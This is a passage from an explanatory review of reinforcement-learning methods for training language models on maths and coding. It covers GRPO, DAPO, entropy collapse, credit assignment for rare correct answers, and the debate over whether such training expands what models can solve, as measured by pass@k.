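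A bandit experiment in *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) gives similar evidence. It had 50 arms whose advantages formed three separate peaks. Li and Li added a penalty to GRPO that made its ideal policy cover all three peaks, but after 4,000 steps GRPO had concentrated on one arm. Their method, which trains the policy to match the distribution of advantages instead of maximizing the expected advantage, recovered all three. On six maths benchmarks, their method averaged 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO.

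### Entropy collapse

As the policy narrows, its entropy falls. Researchers call it entropy collapse when the entropy, averaged over tokens, drops early in training and continues towards zero. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, measured this while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. The entropy started at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and was soon nearly zero.

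Suppose that at some point in an answer, the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likely token's probability to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely token's to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. But the model samples the likely token nine times as often, so most of the reinforcement in correct answers lowers the entropy.

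*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a self-reinforcing loop. When entropy is lower, the model samples fewer unlikely tokens, so the next batch contains fewer of the updates that would raise entropy again. Wrong answers can also lower entropy, because a penalty on an unlikely token moves probability back towards the likely ones.

The collapse also makes the answers within a group more similar, and *DAPO* notes that in some groups they became almost identical. Such answers will usually be all correct or all incorrect.

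### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with problems that have at least one correct and one wrong answer. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on batches of 512 problems, with 16 answers to each. They added dynamic sampling last, after four other changes. The table shows the average score over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition.

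| Training method (each row adds one change) | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Discard uniform groups | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, but the researchers tested it only on top of the other changes, so some of that gain may depend on those changes.

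*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling needs more computation. With groups of eight answers, the model has to generate about three groups to get a usable one when its pass rate is 0.95, and about 13 when its pass rate is 0.01. DAPO's researchers argue that the slowest answers usually determine how long a batch takes, so extra samples don't necessarily slow training much. In their test, the model reached the same score faster with dynamic sampling.

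The filter keeps batches full, but it doesn't help the model learn from problems it never solves. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes combining dynamic sampling with larger advantages for difficult problems. This can strengthen the effect of a rare success, but if every answer is wrong, the advantages are all zero and multiplying them changes nothing.

### Making the rewards differ

Partial credit can separate answers that all fail. Suppose eight programs fail a coding problem, but one passes four of the ten tests and the others pass two each, so that their rewards are 0.4 and 0.2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the better program gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it alone had solved the problem. It would get the same advantage if it had passed only three tests. Small differences in partial credit can therefore have a large effect, even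 when they have little to do with solving the problem.

Another approach is to make the problem easier. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. Its pass rate is 0.01, so 92% of groups are uniform. If the problem statement gives the first step, the pass rate is 0.1 and only 43% are uniform. Once the model gets the second step right 90% of the time, its pass rate on the original problem is 0.09, and just over half its groups are mixed. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their game policies similarly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could do before reinforcement learning.

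All-correct groups can still be useful if the training objective also rewards variety. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of answers instead of single ones. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by a measure of how varied its strategies are, as judged by another language model. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets containing it minus the overall mean score.

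Suppose three of four correct answers use algebra and the fourth uses a diagram. Scoring every pair, with a variety of 1 if the two strategies differ and 0 if they match, gives the diagram answer an advantage of +0.5 and each algebra answer −0.17, whereas GRPO would give all four zero.

If the diagram answer is wrong and the other three are right, the diagram answer still has an advantage of +0.25, while each correct answer has −0.08. Orney and colleagues want this kind of optimism because a promising strategy may fail on its first few attempts. However, with a poor measure of variety, the method could also reward pointless mistakes. If all four answers are wrong, every set scores zero, so this method also doesn't help with problems the model never solves. The researchers report improvements of up to 20% in the chance that at least one of several attempts at a maths problem succeeds.

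### Keeping entropy from falling

The simplest way to keep entropy up is an entropy bonus, but it rewards variety in wrong answers as well as right ones. Jin and colleagues added one to GRPO and tested the trained models on 64 puzzles, giving them 128 attempts at each to make a given value from four kinds of coin. The smallest model solved all 64 puzzles when trained with plain GRPO, but only one when trained with the bonus. The bonus helped a larger model slightly, so its effect depends heavily on the model and probably on the weight of the bonus.

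DAPO instead changes a limit that GRPO inherits from PPO. Normally, the updates from one batch can't usefully raise a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO increases the limit to 28%, so a token can go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

This helps, but the limit can't be the main cause of the collapse. Xu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch, so the limit never applies, but entropy still collapsed in almost the same way.

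Their own method estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower the entropy. If the increases in a batch add up to I and the decreases to D, it calculates

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. With D = 3 and I = 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. Xu and colleagues report the best overall results among the methods they compared, using two models and six maths benchmarks.

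Luo and colleagues adjust token weights only when entropy falls below a target. They then give more weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and, in one version, less weight to unlikely tokens in wrong ones. They report that this kept entropy near the target for more than 5,000 steps in 7-billion-parameter models and improved average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 4% to 8% compared with DAPO and other methods.

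### More credit for rare correct answers

Jin and colleagues' method, ExPPO, changes how credit is divided within a group. It first measures how improbable each answer was, adjusted for length, and converts this to a score u between −1 for the most typical answers and 1 for the rarest. If ρ is the share of correct answers in the group, the new advantage is

Â = A + λ|A|gu,

where g is 1 − ρ for rare answers and ρ for common ones, and the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. A final step rescales the advantages to keep their total size about the same.

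Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct, one rare (u = 0.8) and one common (u = −0.8), and λ is 0.5. Both correct answers start with an advantage of 1.73. Before the final rescaling, the rare answer's advantage rises to 2.25 and the common one's falls to 1.56. Wrong answers receive weaker penalties if they are rare and stronger ones if they are common.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method for 900 steps, using groups of 16 answers. They measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts, averaged over four maths tests.

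| Model | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 41.1% |
| F-GRPO, with less weight on problems the model usually solves | 43.7% |
| ExPPO | 46.1% |

ExPPO clearly beat GRPO, but its lead over the untrained model is uncertain. Its score varied by about two points between repeated tests of the same trained model, and the untrained model was tested only once.

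On the coin puzzles, this model found an average of 4.2 different correct answers with ExPPO and 1.8 with GRPO. This was partly because it got more answers right with ExPPO, but two correct answers chosen at random also differed more often (about 50% of the time, compared with 34% with GRPO). Another recent method, REPO-R, produced correct answers as varied as ExPPO's, but fewer of them. ExPPO still gives zero advantages to groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

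Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, assign credit to individual tokens. They first cut off correct and incorrect answers to 20 maths problems at various points and let the model finish them 64 times. When they cut off correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer again 58% of the time from points where it had been confident and 39% from points where it had been uncertain. When they cut off incorrect answers, it reached the right answer 7% of the time from confident points and 16% from uncertain ones.

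So their method reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in correct answers and penalizes confident choices more strongly in wrong ones. Given 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the original model solved 13 at least once. It solved 10 after training with GRPO and 16 after training with the new method. A model that had already learned to reason solved only one more problem with the new method than with GRPO.

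### Does training find new solutions?

These counts are examples of pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance on one attempt is p, its chance in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model's pass@1 can improve while its pass@k for larger k gets worse. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its average pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

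Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, coding and image-based problems. The trained models scored higher at small k, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

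They argue that training mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Six training algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did let the model solve more problems than its base model could.

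Lucky guesses could exaggerate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The pattern was the same in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

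Entropy collapse explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's choices random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower than the base model's. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 also helped slightly but did not close the gap.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued the opposite, that much longer training on more varied tasks can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

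Later results are mixed. Yeo and colleagues' method beat the base model at 32 attempts on AIME 2024, but the base model might still overtake it with more attempts. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model was still competitive at the largest numbers of attempts. Yu and colleagues found that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 36% to 72%, while its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. In their smaller model, GRPO raised pass@64 by 0.2 points. All these models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

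Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so strictly speaking, its base model could already have produced any solution. But if a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 25% of the time, it will find the solution about once in a million attempts. Training on that problem alone would almost certainly produce only uniform groups. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on each step to 80%, the model would solve the hard problem about one time in nine. Under a pass@k test, this would count as a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

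### Why total entropy is a poor guide

Researchers often track total entropy to check whether a model is still exploring, but it doesn't show whether the variety is among correct or wrong answers. Jin and colleagues compare two policies that each choose among two correct and two wrong answers and are right half the time. The first assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 to the correct answers and 0.25 to each wrong answer. The second assigns 0.25 to each correct answer and 0.49 and 0.01 to the wrong ones. Both have an entropy of 1.09, but the first has almost stopped giving one of the two correct answers.

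Yu and colleagues split the entropy of a model's answers into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + pH(correct answers) + (1 − p)H(wrong answers).

The first part measures uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, and the other two measure variety among its correct answers and among its wrong ones. A fall in total entropy could mean that the model is making fewer kinds of mistake, which is harmless, or that it is losing correct solutions.

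In experiments that trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, higher entropy didn't reliably go with higher accuracy. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. The models' uncertainty over tokens was also generally higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. This held in all 12 comparisons on the same problems, though in two the difference could have been due to chance.

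To measure useful variety, the researchers used a language model to group valid correct answers by strategy, and checked its groupings against human judgments. They calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategy distribution. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a split of 98% to 2% counts as 1.1. Each trained model's effective number of strategies was between 83.7% and 99.9% of its base model's.

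Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64 on MATH500. This fits the idea that variety among correct answers helps when a model has many attempts, but the comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size, with one training run each. The number of strategies kept was a weak predictor of single-attempt accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but scored 77.2% on MATH500, more than five points higher.
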